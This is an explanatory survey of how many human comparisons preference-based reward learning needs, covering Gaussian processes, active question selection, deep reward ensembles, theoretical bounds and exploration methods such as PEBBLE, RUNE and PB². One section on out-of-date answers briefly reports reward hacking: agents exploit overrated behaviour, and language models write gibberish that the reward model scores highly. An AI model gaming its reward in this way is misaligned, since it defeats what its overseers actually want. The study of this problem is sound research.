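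A Gaussian process can learn a curved function without a formula chosen in advance. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, and it estimates the reward of every trajectory along with the uncertainty of that estimate. An answer about two trajectories changes the estimates for similar trajectories a lot and for very different ones hardly at all. The uncertainty then shows where another question would help.

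Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, combined a Gaussian process model with actively chosen comparisons. They describe a trade-off in which methods with linear rewards need a highly structured model, those with less structured rewards need very large amounts of data, and a Gaussian process lies somewhere in between.

The idea already existed in preference learning. Akrour and colleagues describe an earlier graphics tool that showed one rendering of an image at a time and asked the user to rank it against previous ones. The tool fitted a Gaussian process to the answers, then showed the rendering with the greatest expected improvement over the current best.

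The robot that learned to hand over a bottle also used a Gaussian process. The process related the settings of the robot's policy directly to how much the person liked the result, so the program could estimate the person's response to new settings without moving the arm. Wirth and colleagues find this approach attractive when a policy has few settings and running many trials is impractical. They doubt it would work for policies with many settings, because a Gaussian process needs many samples to capture a complicated policy.

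As a rough calculation, suppose each answer gives a Gaussian process information only about trajectories within a region spanning a quarter of each feature's range. Covering every combination then takes 4 regions for one feature, 16 for two, 256 for four and about a million for ten. In a linear model, an estimate of the weight on speed applies at every speed. Adding a feature to a linear model therefore adds a fixed number of answers, while adding one to a Gaussian process can multiply them, unless the reward is very smooth or only a small region matters.

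### Did choosing the questions help?

Hejna and Sadigh (2022) write in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that, for simple or linear rewards, actively choosing which questions to ask is not significantly more data-efficient in practice than sampling them at random. The claim is surprising coming from Sadigh, who had led the work on volume removal five years earlier. They use it to argue for training the reward model on other tasks first.

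They support the claim by citing *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021), which is about active learning for programs that answer questions about pictures, and *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell et al., 2018). Neither title mentions preferences, robots or linear rewards. Disappointing results from active learning elsewhere are a reason for suspicion, but they are poor evidence about a model with four weights.

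The direct evidence mostly suggests that choosing questions actively speeds up learning. Sadigh and colleagues reported in 2017 that their method found the desired reward for a simulated car faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't generate new trajectories for them. However, they were testing their own method, and on only one task.

Akrour and colleagues tested their selection rule separately from the rest of APRIL. A program drew a hidden set of weights, and the rule repeatedly picked one of 1,000 random points to compare with the best so far. They ran this test 101 times each with 10, 20, 50 and 100 features. The rule did well, but random choice caught up as the number of features grew. With few features, a cruder rule that picked the point with the largest single coordinate also did surprisingly well in the early rounds.

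Geometry helps explain this result. With two features, the possible ratios between the weights correspond to directions on a circle. One answer leaves half the circle, and five more answers that each halve what remains leave an arc of less than 6 degrees. A random question cuts through that arc only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, the earlier answers already determine the new one, so choosing questions matters enormously. With 100 features, a random question can almost always still go either way until there have been about 100 answers, so it is rarely wasted, though it may split the space unevenly. Akrour and colleagues also point to their own approximation, which gets less accurate as features are added.

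The 2021 experiments by Bıyık and colleagues can't settle the matter because they compare information gain only with volume removal, not with random questions. Information gain was clearly better in all four simulated tasks, but volume removal may be a weak baseline if it often asks people to choose between near-identical trajectories. A 2017 review of the field by Wirth and colleagues found no exhaustive comparison of the rules for choosing questions.

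Hejna and Sadigh's claim therefore looks too strong for rewards with a handful of features, where a long run of random questions must become repetitive. It is more plausible with dozens of features and few questions. These experiments do not show in either case that choosing the questions was the main reason for the low counts. With four weights, even a method that wasted half its questions would need only about 54 answers to reach the precision an ideal method reaches with 27.

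### Features chosen in advance and long searches between questions

The low counts depended on work that they don't include, much of it spent on the features. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) present *APReL*, a software library that collects these methods. They assume that the features are known and that the reward is linear in them, which they say is a common way to keep the calculations manageable. Wirth and colleagues object that choosing the features in advance shifts the problem to the user and usually takes expert knowledge.

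For example, the tossing robot's four features were how far the object travelled, how high it went, how many times it flipped and how close it landed to a basket. A designer who writes a program to count flips has already largely defined a flip for the robot, so the comparisons only have to establish how much the person cares about flips. If the program didn't count them, no number of comparisons could teach the robot to prefer them. APRIL's clusters didn't depend on a designer's features in this way, but each state in its two test problems was just two numbers, so the clusters could miss little.

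The small number of answers also leaves out the searching done between questions. APRIL's evolutionary search had to run many trial policies to find one worth showing. Wirth and colleagues say that such direct searches typically suit policies with fewer than a hundred adjustable numbers. Planning can replace the trial runs, but it requires an accurate model of how the world responds to each action, and a planner may exploit small errors in the model to produce movements that the real robot can't carry out. Sadigh's group had a simulator, so they could generate questions for their simulated car.

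The search can also keep the teacher waiting. In an earlier study in the 2021 article, 15 people each gave a real robot arm one demonstration and answered 15 volume-removal questions. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes per person, and several participants complained about the wait. A contractor working for Christiano and colleagues could have compared 9 to 15 pairs of short clips in 45 seconds.

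When Bıyık and colleagues later compared volume removal with information gain, they avoided the delay by preparing 500,000 random pairs in advance and picking the best from those. Another remedy in *APReL* is to generate several questions at once. This shortens the wait but takes more questions overall, because the program can't use the answer to one question when choosing the next in the same batch. The highest-scoring questions also tend to be nearly identical, so the library includes methods that vary the questions in each batch.

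## Why does a deep reward model need so many more answers?

Deep methods lack most of what let older methods learn from fewer answers. Nobody gives the reward model a list of features, and there is no time to search for the ideal question between answers. Akrour describes the 2017 design of Christiano and colleagues as a set of concessions that let preference learning work with deep networks. The design draws its questions from behaviour the agent has already recorded, estimates uncertainty from three networks, and selects the clips on which those networks disagree most.

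Christiano and colleagues tested some of these choices with ablations, experiments that remove one part of the system at a time. They used simulated answers, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, with minor exceptions. Because the number of answers stayed the same, the ablations show how much worse an agent became without each part, but not how many extra answers would have made up the difference.

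### Learning features from yes-or-no answers

A linear method with four features has four weights to learn. The Atari reward model has at least 60,000, because it passes four stacked images through four layers of small image filters and a layer of 64 units before it outputs one number. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out that a comparison provides at most one bit of information, so 5,500 answers provide less than a tenth of a bit per weight. Fixing 60,000 weights to within a hundredth of their range would take about 400,000 perfect answers, by the counting argument for linear rewards.

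The number of weights in a network is a poor estimate of how many answers it needs. The network learned several of the games with fewer answers than weights. Many settings of the weights produce the same rewards, and Zhou and Biyik build on evidence that good solutions lie in a much smaller subspace of the possible weights. But a flexible network can fit a few hundred answers perfectly and still predict other answers badly. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the answers from each reward model and used them to check its predictions. With 700 answers, each network learned from only about 440 different ones.

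An answer also doesn't show which of a robot clip's 15 to 60 steps mattered. Suppose a hopper stumbles, recovers and lands well, and the person prefers that clip because of the landing. Fitting the answer pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the clip, including the stumble. Only other comparisons can correct this, such as one in which a hopper stumbles and doesn't recover. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call working out which steps mattered the credit assignment problem. A designer who supplied "landed upright" as a feature would have solved much of that problem in advance.

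When Christiano and colleagues replaced the robot clips with single frames, performance fell so much that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. A single frame removes the ambiguity about which moment the person judged, but it gives the network information about only that moment.

The one-bit limit can't be the whole explanation either, because more informative answers don't always help. In another ablation, the simulated teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip, which carries far more information than a comparison. On the robot tasks, the reward model still learned much better from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues think this was because the size of the rewards varied so much that the network had trouble predicting them. On Atari they had clipped the rewards, so the network effectively predicted only their sign, and neither kind of answer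 was consistently better.

Some evidence suggests that ready-made features reduce the number of answers needed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) note that a model already trained on large amounts of text needs far fewer labelled examples for a new task than a model trained from scratch.

Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that would have made the tasks easier. In the standard robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent a clue that falling matters. They replaced this with a penalty the agent had to learn about. They also covered the score in the Atari games, because a network might trivially learn the reward by reading it. These changes made the experiments a better test of learning from preferences but probably raised the number of answers needed.

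### Asking only about recorded behaviour

Akrour doubts that the agent's recordings contain enough variety, especially early in training. Christiano and colleagues' instructions to their contractors suggest what poor recordings look like. For the pole-balancing task, the researchers warned of many ties in which the pole had already fallen, and many clips that were impossible to judge because the pole was off screen.

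Simulated answers had similar problems. In Atari games where points are rare, both clips often had zero reward, so the simulated teacher declared a tie. Christiano and colleagues say that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they aren't too common, and that ties never made up a large majority of the data. But the network can't learn what scoring a point looks like from a tie between two clips in which no points are scored.

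An earlier method by Aaron Wilson and colleagues could place the system in any state, so both clips could start from the same situation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't do this because, in their larger environments, an agent could never reach most randomly chosen states, and good behaviour occupied only a small part of the space. Their clips generally began in different states, which made them harder to compare. They told the Atari contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, even if one agent had more lives or was on a later level.

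None of the 2017 ablations measured how many extra answers this limitation requires, because every version of the system drew its questions from the agent's own recordings. Gleave and Irving acknowledge a similar gap in their experiment with written summaries. They chose questions from a fixed collection, and newly written pairs might have been more informative. Akrour reports that Lee and colleagues improved feedback efficiency on several robot tasks by letting the agent explore before the first question, which suggests that variety matters.

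### What three networks can and can't reveal

Akrour questions whether disagreement among three networks fitted to the same answers can show what they haven't learned, since they may differ only because they started from different random weights. The networks in the original system differed slightly more than that, because each was fitted to its own random resample of the answers. But three networks are still a tiny sample of all the networks that would fit the answers. If none of them has learned anything about backflips, they may all make the same completely wrong prediction.

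In the 2017 ablations, choosing questions by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called their method a "crude approximation" for this reason. Gleave and Irving say it helped on around three quarters of tasks. Another ablation used just one reward model, which leaves no disagreement to measure, so it also chose its questions at random. Comparing it with the full system therefore mixes the effect of choosing questions with the effect of averaging several models. A comparison with the three-network version that used random questions isolates the effect of averaging.

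Gleave and Irving tested more directly whether choosing pairs by disagreement helps. They trained reward models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a language model with 417 million weights. At each step, the program drew 16 pairs at random and picked the pair that looked most informative, until it had used 4,096 answers. They tried picking the pair the ensemble disagreed about most, the pair a single model was least sure about, and the pair containing the summary that a randomly chosen member of the ensemble rated highest. None of these methods produced significantly more accurate reward models than picking at random.

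To find out why, the researchers needed to know where the ensemble was wrong, so they trained one model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, with answers drawn from those predictions, and compared how much its members disagreed on each pair with the ensemble's error on that pair. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement and error ranked the pairs in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Larger ensembles and larger networks improved it only modestly.

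Gleave and Irving suspect their networks were too similar. All of them began as copies of the same language model and differed only in their final layer and their random sample of answers. Reward models for robots and games usually start from separate random weights, so their disagreement may be more useful, though the mixed results from 2017 suggest it is still unreliable.

A small linear model allows a much better estimate of uncertainty because the program can keep a probability for every possible set of weights, as the methods from Sadigh's group did. The simplest version for a neural network would use a covariance matrix, a table of how the uncertainty in each weight relates to the uncertainty in every other. This table has 16 entries for four weights and 3.6 billion for 60,000. Zhou and Biyik avoid such a large table by tracking uncertainty only within a small subspace of the weights.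 In simulated tests, their method needed no more answers than any of four common alternatives.

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about the reward could lead to wasted questions. Akrour argues that choosing questions by disagreement explores too much, because the agent doesn't need accurate rewards for behaviour it will never use.

### Answers that go out of date

An agent trained on a learned reward looks for whatever scores highly, so it will pick out behaviour that the reward model overrates, even if the model is right on average. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward will, on average, look about 3.2 units better than it is.

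The endless volleys in Pong appeared in the ablation where Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start. Gleave and Irving describe the same problem in language models, which can learn to write gibberish that the reward model scores highly. Earlier researchers prevented this by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but the penalty may also limit how well it learns the task.

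New answers can correct these errors, but the agent then changes its behaviour and may find others. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked questions throughout training, but less often as it went on. On Atari, the rate fell to about half its initial level after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. Asking too few questions at the start was also risky, because a policy trained on a meaningless reward might never recover. They therefore trained the Atari reward model on its first answers before the agent began to learn.

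The Atari reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 answers at any time, so that older answers wouldn't outweigh new ones. By the end, it had received 5,500 answers and was no longer training on the first 2,500, though these had helped the agent reach the next stage of the game.

The timing of the answers also mattered. With human feedback, the hopper made irregular progress because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. A linear method with good features is less sensitive to timing because its weights still apply when the agent's behaviour changes.

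### A control problem behind every question

The value of a question depends on what the agent would do after hearing the answer. Akrour describes an ideal measure called expected posterior utility:

$$\text{EPU}(q)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid q)\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi)\mid q,r\big]$$

Here *q* is the question, *r* is a possible answer, and *U*(π) is how much the person would like the results of policy π. The formula finds the best policy the agent could choose after each answer, then averages the values of those policies, weighted by how likely each answer is. Each "max" is a full reinforcement-learning problem, so comparing 100 possible questions with two answers each means solving 200 of them.

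Some versions need less computation. The expected utility of selection, which APRIL used, is much easier to calculate and leads to the same best question under some models of how people answer. Posterior sampling is simpler still. The program draws two reward functions that fit the answers so far, finds the best policy for each, and shows the person a trajectory from each policy. This requires solving two reinforcement-learning problems per question, or one if the program reuses the previous policy.

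Even one training run per question takes a long time with deep networks. An Atari run took Christiano and colleagues about a day. At that rate, a person answering two dozen questions would wait a day for each one, or about 24 days in total.

Deep reinforcement learning is also unreliable. Akrour notes that results vary greatly with the random starting point and that performance can collapse during training. Suppose a comparison is meant to test whether the person likes backflips, but the training run only produces a hopper that falls over. The person prefers the other clip because the hopper fell, so the answer is correct but teaches the agent nothing about backflips.

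Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of the answers, but they left this to future work. The number of answers this would have saved is hard to measure, because no solver can reliably find the best policy for tasks like these.

### How the number of comparisons grows in theory

Mathematicians have proved limits on how many comparisons an agent needs, at least for simpler reward models. Novoseller and colleagues believed their 2019 guarantee was the first for preference-based reinforcement learning. Their method, dueling posterior sampling, also has to learn how the environment responds to actions. For each question, it draws two reward functions along with two estimates of those responses.

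The guarantee concerns regret, the total return the agent loses over *T* steps because it doesn't yet follow the best policy. With *S* states and *A* actions, regret eventually grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

The average loss per step therefore shrinks as the agent practises, but the number of steps needed to reach a given average loss grows with $S^2A\log A$. One of the paper's test problems, RiverSwim, has 6 states and 2 actions. Another, the car on the hill, has 3 actions and states divided into 100 cells. By this formula, the car needs about 660 times as many steps as RiverSwim, and as many times more comparisons if the runs are equally long. A robot with ten measurements, each divided into ten levels, would have ten billion states.

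Features avoid this explosion because the agent no longer needs a separate reward for every state. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features. Their method fits the weights to the answers so far, draws random weights to encourage exploration, and trains a policy for them. It then compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. For a version that only explores during training, they prove that the number of comparisons needed is at most of the order

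$$N=\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\kappa\,d^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

With high probability, the final policy's expected return is then within ε of the best possible. The symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the formula shows how the number grows but not its actual value. Going from 4 features to 40 multiplies the number by 1,000, and halving ε multiplies it by 4.

The factor κ accounts for how little we learn from an answer when one trajectory is obviously better, because the person would almost certainly give the same answer even if the weights were somewhat different. It is the inverse of the logistic curve's slope at the largest possible difference between the two totals. The slope is steepest, at ¼, when the totals are equal, so κ is at least 4. If the totals can differ by as much as 10, the slope there is about 1/22,000 and κ is about 22,000.

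This growth is much steeper than in the counting argument, where the number of answers rose only in proportion to *d*. Unlike that argument, the bound allows for noisy answers and for an agent that has to explore to find its questions. The bound is an upper limit, so a method may need far fewer comparisons in practice. Part of the growth with *d* comes from exploring at random. Earlier researchers proved a bound with *d*² in place of *d*³, plus a term that depends on the number of states, but their method relies on a calculation that is not feasible in practice.

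A second version of the algorithm collects a batch of trajectory pairs, then uses optimal experimental design to choose the pairs whose features differ in ways that earlier questions covered least. In the worst case this can't save much, because Sekhari and colleagues had already proved that the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of rounds to keep regret this low. But in a simulated pole-balancing task, it achieved the highest return of the three versions tested, with significantly fewer questions. A program gave the answers, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple control tasks.

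*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the best final policy by adding new comparisons to an existing set. For a fixed starting set, the paper's bound implies that the number of new comparisons grows with $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$, where *H* is the number of steps in a run. Doubling the length of a run would therefore multiply that number by eight. More starting data and a more competent rater both reduce the number.

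The exact method is hard to compute, so the paper also gives an approximation. It randomly ignores about a quarter of the new answers and 40% of the old ones, adds random changes to its starting assumptions, and refits the reward. It does this twice for each question to get two plausible reward functions. This resembles training an ensemble on random resamples, except that the program makes new fits for every question. On RiverSwim and the car problem, the approximation did better than dueling posterior sampling.

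Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, come closer to neural networks by allowing any sufficiently smooth reward. They measure smoothness with a kernel, a formula for how similar two situations are, which also underlies Gaussian processes. After *K* comparisons, regret grows no faster than *K* to the power

$$1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)},\qquad \beta=1+\frac{2\nu}{d}$$

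apart from logarithms and factors that don't depend on *K*. Here ν is the smoothness of the kernel, and *d* is the number of inputs that describe a state and action, not the number of features. With ν = 2.5 and two inputs, halving the average regret takes about 33 times as many comparisons according to this bound. With 20 inputs, it takes about 10²⁷ times as many. The second figure is no use as a forecast, and Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible. But it shows how little smoothness alone guarantees when there are many inputs.

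These proofs rely on assumptions that deep reward models don't meet. The most important is that the features, or the kernel, are fixed before the first answer. Fitting a linear reward to comparisons is then a convex problem, so a standard program can find the best fit. A neural network changes its features as it learns, and training may end in any of many solutions. Pavlovic and colleagues point to the neural tangent kernel, a known link between kernels and neural networks. But it describes extremely wide networks whose features barely change during training, so it leaves out the feature learning that makes deep reward models different.

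The proofs also assume that the agent can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it draws. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used a common deep reinforcement-learning algorithm for this in their experiment, but it doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal policy. The proofs also assume that people's answers follow a fixed formula. Novoseller and colleagues assume that the chance of preferring one trajectory to another rises linearly with the difference in total reward, while the later proofs use the Bradley-Terry model.

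Treating every weight of a network as a feature doesn't give a useful bound either. With *d* = 60,000, *d*³ is about 200 trillion, yet 5,500 answers were enough for some Atari games. A useful bound would depend on how many different directions in the space of weights the answers have to determine, and none of these proofs provides that number for a deep network.

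## Can the agent produce behaviour worth asking about?

Choosing carefully among recorded clips can't help much if the agent has never done anything worth judging. Some deep methods therefore change the agent's behaviour so that it produces clips more worth asking about. In simulation this has reduced the number of comparisons, but it requires extra practice, extra computation or both. One method adds about ten practice runs before the first question, and another quadruples the computing time.

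### Exploring before the first question

In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question, so that the first clips show more than random movement. During this phase, it tries to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

$$\mathcal{H}(s)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s)\big]$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of the agent's visits around state *s*. The entropy is high when the visits are spread widely.

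Nobody can calculate $p(s)$ directly for a robot with dozens of measurements, but the distances between stored states give an estimate. If even the *k*-th nearest stored state is far from *s*, the agent has rarely been nearby. With *q* measurements, the estimated density falls in proportion to that distance to the power *q*, so $-\log p(s)$ rises with the logarithm of the distance. PEBBLE therefore gives each step the reward

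$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the *k*-th nearest stored state. A state whose *k*-th neighbour is 2 units away earns 0.69, and one whose *k*-th neighbour is 0.1 units away earns −2.3. The program then divides these values by a running estimate of their standard deviation.

On the movement tasks, the 10,000 steps of exploration are about ten full runs, and Lee and colleagues counted those steps in their results. Exploration uses no comparisons and very little of the total practice.

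PEBBLE's other main change is relabelling, or recalculating every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gave a stumble a reward of 0.6, and a later one, trained on more answers, gives it −0.3. Without relabelling, the training algorithm, soft actor-critic, would keep training the agent on the old 0.6, which rewards stumbling. Relabelling takes some computation but no new practice by the agent or answers from people.

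With a simulated teacher, Lee and colleagues tested budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 comparisons on three movement tasks. With 1,400, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They also updated Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer training algorithm, but even with 2,100 comparisons it didn't match that algorithm trained on the true reward. The budgets for six robot-arm tasks were much larger, at 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for four of them and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At three to five seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

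Two other tests isolate the effect of exploration, which these comparisons between whole systems can't do because PEBBLE also changed the training algorithm and the rule for choosing clips. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding exploration then improved both final performance and learning speed. Adding the same exploration phase to the updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method helped on two of the three movement tasks. Exploration therefore improved both feedback efficiency and environment-sample efficiency, but the tests don't show how many comparisons it replaced.

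The researchers themselves taught a simulated hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Fifty is close to the numbers used by the older methods. However, the two systems differ in more than exploration, and a backflip has no true reward for checking whether the results were equally good.

State entropy doesn't depend on what the person wants. A robot exploring a kitchen this way might get as much credit for scattering the cutlery as for putting it away. PEBBLE also stops rewarding exploration once the questions begin, so later clips come from an agent trying to maximise its current estimate of the reward.

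### A bonus for disagreement about the reward

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent exploring while it learns from answers. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus wherever the reward models disagree:

$$r^{\text{total}}(s,a)=\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s,a)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s,a),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

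The first term is the average prediction of three reward models, and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is the standard deviation of their predictions. Suppose the models predict rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for one action, and 0, 0.5 and 1 for another. Both averages are 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.41. With $\beta_0=0.05$, the value Liang and colleagues used, the bonuses are 0.004 and 0.02. The second action scores slightly higher, so the agent is more likely to try it, and clips of it can then be shown to the teacher.

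The bonus shrinks during training so that the agent eventually concentrates on the predicted reward. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates, which halve the bonus about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps, and reported the best results. PEBBLE without a bonus had no such setting to tune, so the comparison slightly favours RUNE.

They tested both methods on robot-arm tasks, with a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. The success rates below are averages over five runs.

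| Task | Full / half budget | PEBBLE, full | PEBBLE, half | PEBBLE with RUNE, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 / 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 / 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 / 2,500 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Open a door | 4,000 / 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Close a door | 1,000 / 500 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Close a window | 1,000 / 500 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

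On every task, PEBBLE with the bonus did at least as well with half the comparisons as PEBBLE alone did with the full budget. The same was true of a button-pressing task with a different training algorithm, where the success rate was 0.51 with the bonus and 10,000 comparisons, and 0.46 with no bonus and 20,000 comparisons.

That suggests a saving of about half, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. On three of the tasks, PEBBLE on its own did almost as well with half the comparisons, so matching its full-budget result there was easy. A single run can also change the results a great deal. For closing a door with 500 comparisons, PEBBLE had a success rate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

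With the same number of comparisons, agents using RUNE also learned in fewer environment steps than agents using PEBBLE alone. Three other exploration bonuses, including state entropy applied throughout training, also helped, but less than RUNE. RUNE adds little computation because the three reward models already exist and the program only has to store their standard deviation along with their average. Two of the other bonuses require extra networks that predict the agent's next state.

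On the door-opening task, the rewards learned with RUNE were closer to the true reward, so the agent does seem to have produced behaviour more worth asking about. This is a little surprising, because ensemble disagreement can be a poor indicator of error. An exploration bonus may not need as accurate a measure of uncertainty as a rule for selecting questions does, since even a poor measure can push the agent to try something new.

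### Telling candidate policies apart

Disagreement about the reward doesn't always affect the agent's decisions. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot collecting food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It can make only four moves, and two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one leads to the apple and the other to the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods, but the robot needs only two questions, about the apple and the corn, to choose a route.

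Their method applies this idea in four steps:

1. The program draws several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far and trains a policy for each.
2. It finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most.
4. It updates the reward model with the answer, and from time to time it also updates the candidate policies.

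If $\hat G(\pi)$ is the estimated return of policy π and *D* is the set of answers so far, the second and third steps are

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\mid D\big)$$

$$q^*=\arg\max_q I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\,(q,\hat y)\mid D\big)$$

where *H* is entropy, *I* is information gain and $\hat y$ is the unknown answer to question *q*.

With a Gaussian process as the reward model, both steps only require comparing variances. Suppose the robot's estimates of the foods' rewards are independent and each has variance 1. The difference in reward between the two routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, so it has variance 2. An exact rating of the apple would lower this variance to 1, and an exact rating of the corn would then lower it to 0. Rating the cherry instead would leave it at 2.

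This comes closer than PEBBLE or RUNE to the earlier active methods. Like APRIL's expected utility of selection, it values a question by its effect on the choice of behaviour. Theory also supports the focus on differences. Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning that they favour behaviour that might be very good. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can keep collecting comparisons that do little to reduce uncertainty about the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. In the worst case, their losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds for an exponentially long time. Li and Yan instead direct comparisons towards those differences. The randomised exploration of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also avoids optimism, mainly because optimistic methods are hard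 to compute.

Lindner and colleagues tested a Gaussian process version on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged walker, which had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated teacher rated clips numerically. The researchers measured regret, the shortfall in return compared with a policy trained on the true reward. After 20 ratings, the swimmer's regret was 2.4, compared with 11.8 to 13.3 for three other ways of choosing questions. The walker's was 2.2, compared with 15 to 17.5. The method found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

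Twenty ratings are not equivalent to 20 comparisons, and the setup also made learning much easier. Lindner and colleagues gave the program 39 features, three for each of the corridor's 13 cells, and the true reward was a weighted sum of them. A fixed policy that travelled the whole corridor supplied the clips, so the test shows the benefit of selecting questions, not of generating new behaviour.

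The savings also took a lot of computing. A run took about 40 hours when the program updated its candidate policies after every answer, compared with two to three hours for the other methods. Training the candidates only once, at the start, cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the walker, but regret rose to 7.6 and 12. Both robots still did better than with the other methods.

Lindner and colleagues also built a deep version, which does generate behaviour for its questions. A neural network learns the features from comparisons, and the program estimates uncertainty only in the network's last layer. Training a new candidate policy for every question would take too long, so the program keeps three candidates and updates them regularly alongside the main policy. It draws pairs of clips from all four.

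This version received 1,400 simulated comparisons on each of eight robot tasks. On average, it learned good policies significantly faster than methods that asked random questions or questions chosen to learn the whole reward. Results varied by task. It was clearly better on the hopper, about the same on a two-legged walker, and worse than random questions on a running robot. A version without clips from the candidate policies did better on the swimmer but usually did worse, which suggests that generating behaviour helped.

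The advantage was therefore much less consistent with a deep network than on the corridor tasks. Measuring uncertainty only in the last layer may miss what the rest of the network has yet to learn, but the tasks and the type of answer also changed, which could explain the difference. Every method had the same number of comparisons, so the average gain was in feedback efficiency. Whether the method also reduces the practice the agent needs is less clear, since Lindner and colleagues assume that environment steps are easy to obtain. Training four policies took about 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods.

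### A population of different policies

A single agent tends to settle on one way of behaving, so its clips grow more alike. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, argue that the agent may then never discover behaviour the person would like better, and that the person may struggle to tell the clips apart. Their method therefore trains three agents at once and compares clips from different agents.

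One of the agents, called the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network, the discriminator, looks at a state and estimates the probability $q(i\mid s)$ that agent *i* produced it. The bonus is

$$\log q(i\mid s)-\log\tfrac13$$

The bonus is 0 for a state that all three agents are equally likely to have visited. If the discriminator gives a 90% probability that the state came from agent *i*, that agent's bonus is about 1, and at 10% it is about −1.2. The program rescales and caps these values, then multiplies them by 0.25 on movement tasks and 0.5 on navigation tasks.

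An agent could earn this bonus by doing something distinctive but useless, such as lying on its back. To discourage this, the program gives an agent the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's. As written, the rule works only for positive returns. If the anchor's return were −100, another agent would need −90, which is better than the anchor. After each round of questions, the other two agents copy the anchor's networks, and the program turns off the bonus for about 5,000 steps so that all three can adapt to the new reward.

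A maze experiment shows how the population can help. Driss and colleagues compared PB² with QPA, a method by Xiao Hu and colleagues that selects random pairs of clips for comparison from a single agent's latest behaviour. After four comparisons, both methods favoured the upper left of the maze, which was the wrong area. QPA still favoured that area after 20. With PB², one of the three agents had found a better route by the twelfth comparison. Comparing its clips with those of the other two improved their shared reward model, and by the sixteenth comparison all three agents were heading the right way.

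The table gives average true returns over five runs in the maze and in an open arena. Higher is better. An agent that headed straight for the goal in the arena would score roughly −70.

| Task | Comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| Arena | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
| Arena | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| Arena | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
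| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 58 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 66 |
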